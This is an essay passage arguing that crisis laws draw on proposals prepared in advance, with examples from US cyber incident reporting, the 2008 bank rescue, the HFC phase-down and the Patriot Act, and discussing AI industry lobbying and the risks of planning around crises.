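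gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, argues that almost everything in a crisis law comes from proposals that somebody had already written and people whom officials already trusted. One example is the 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. It drew on more than 80 recommendations from the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which had published them nine months before the discovery of SolarWinds, a large hack of government and company networks. The case is good evidence for preparation but not for a single shock, because the law passed fifteen months after that discovery, and in between a ransomware attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline.

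The bank rescue of October 2008 is a more complicated example. gabsherm traces it to a three-page Treasury proposal from before the crisis. Officials did sketch a rescue that spring, but the House voted down the first bill, and the final law was more than a hundred pages long. Congress approved $700 billion mainly for the Treasury to buy bad mortgage assets. Within two weeks, the Treasury had decided to buy bank shares instead. A ready proposal can therefore secure money without settling how the government uses it. An emergency fund for cyber defence could similarly end up paying for a state AI project.

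AI companies are better prepared than most of their critics to influence policy after a shock. gabsherm counts more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists working on AI. Signé cites scholars who call the largest technology companies "super policy entrepreneurs" because they can draw attention to one problem over another, offer their own products as the solution, and lobby for it. After a blackout, they could be discussing the response with officials before campaigners had secured a meeting.

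A Chatham House paper recommends "off-the-shelf" agreements that governments can adopt quickly. Its example is an American-led draft to gradually reduce hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. The draft was ready years before countries agreed on it in 2016. The paper also suggests emergency powers that take effect only under conditions set in advance and remain subject to courts and public scrutiny.

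Planning around a crisis is unreliable, though. Most policy windows close without major change, and a plan for a blackout may be useless after an epidemic or a bank run. Campaigners who wait for a disaster may also neglect reforms they could win without one. Some people also think such planning is improper, because it gives advocates a reason to exaggerate or even welcome a crisis and can help them pass measures the public would reject in calmer times.

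Chatham House replies that it doesn't claim a crisis is desirable. It adds that crises often produce governance, good or bad, and that people who haven't prepared will have to live with other people's choices. This argument is a good defence of measures that are useful even without a crisis, such as incident reporting and stronger power grids. It is less convincing for a crash programme or a takeover, which might pass only because people were frightened.

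Publishing such plans early, as the commission did with its AGI proposal, at least gives critics time to find faults. Time limits are a weaker protection. Congress set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 it made nearly all of them permanent.
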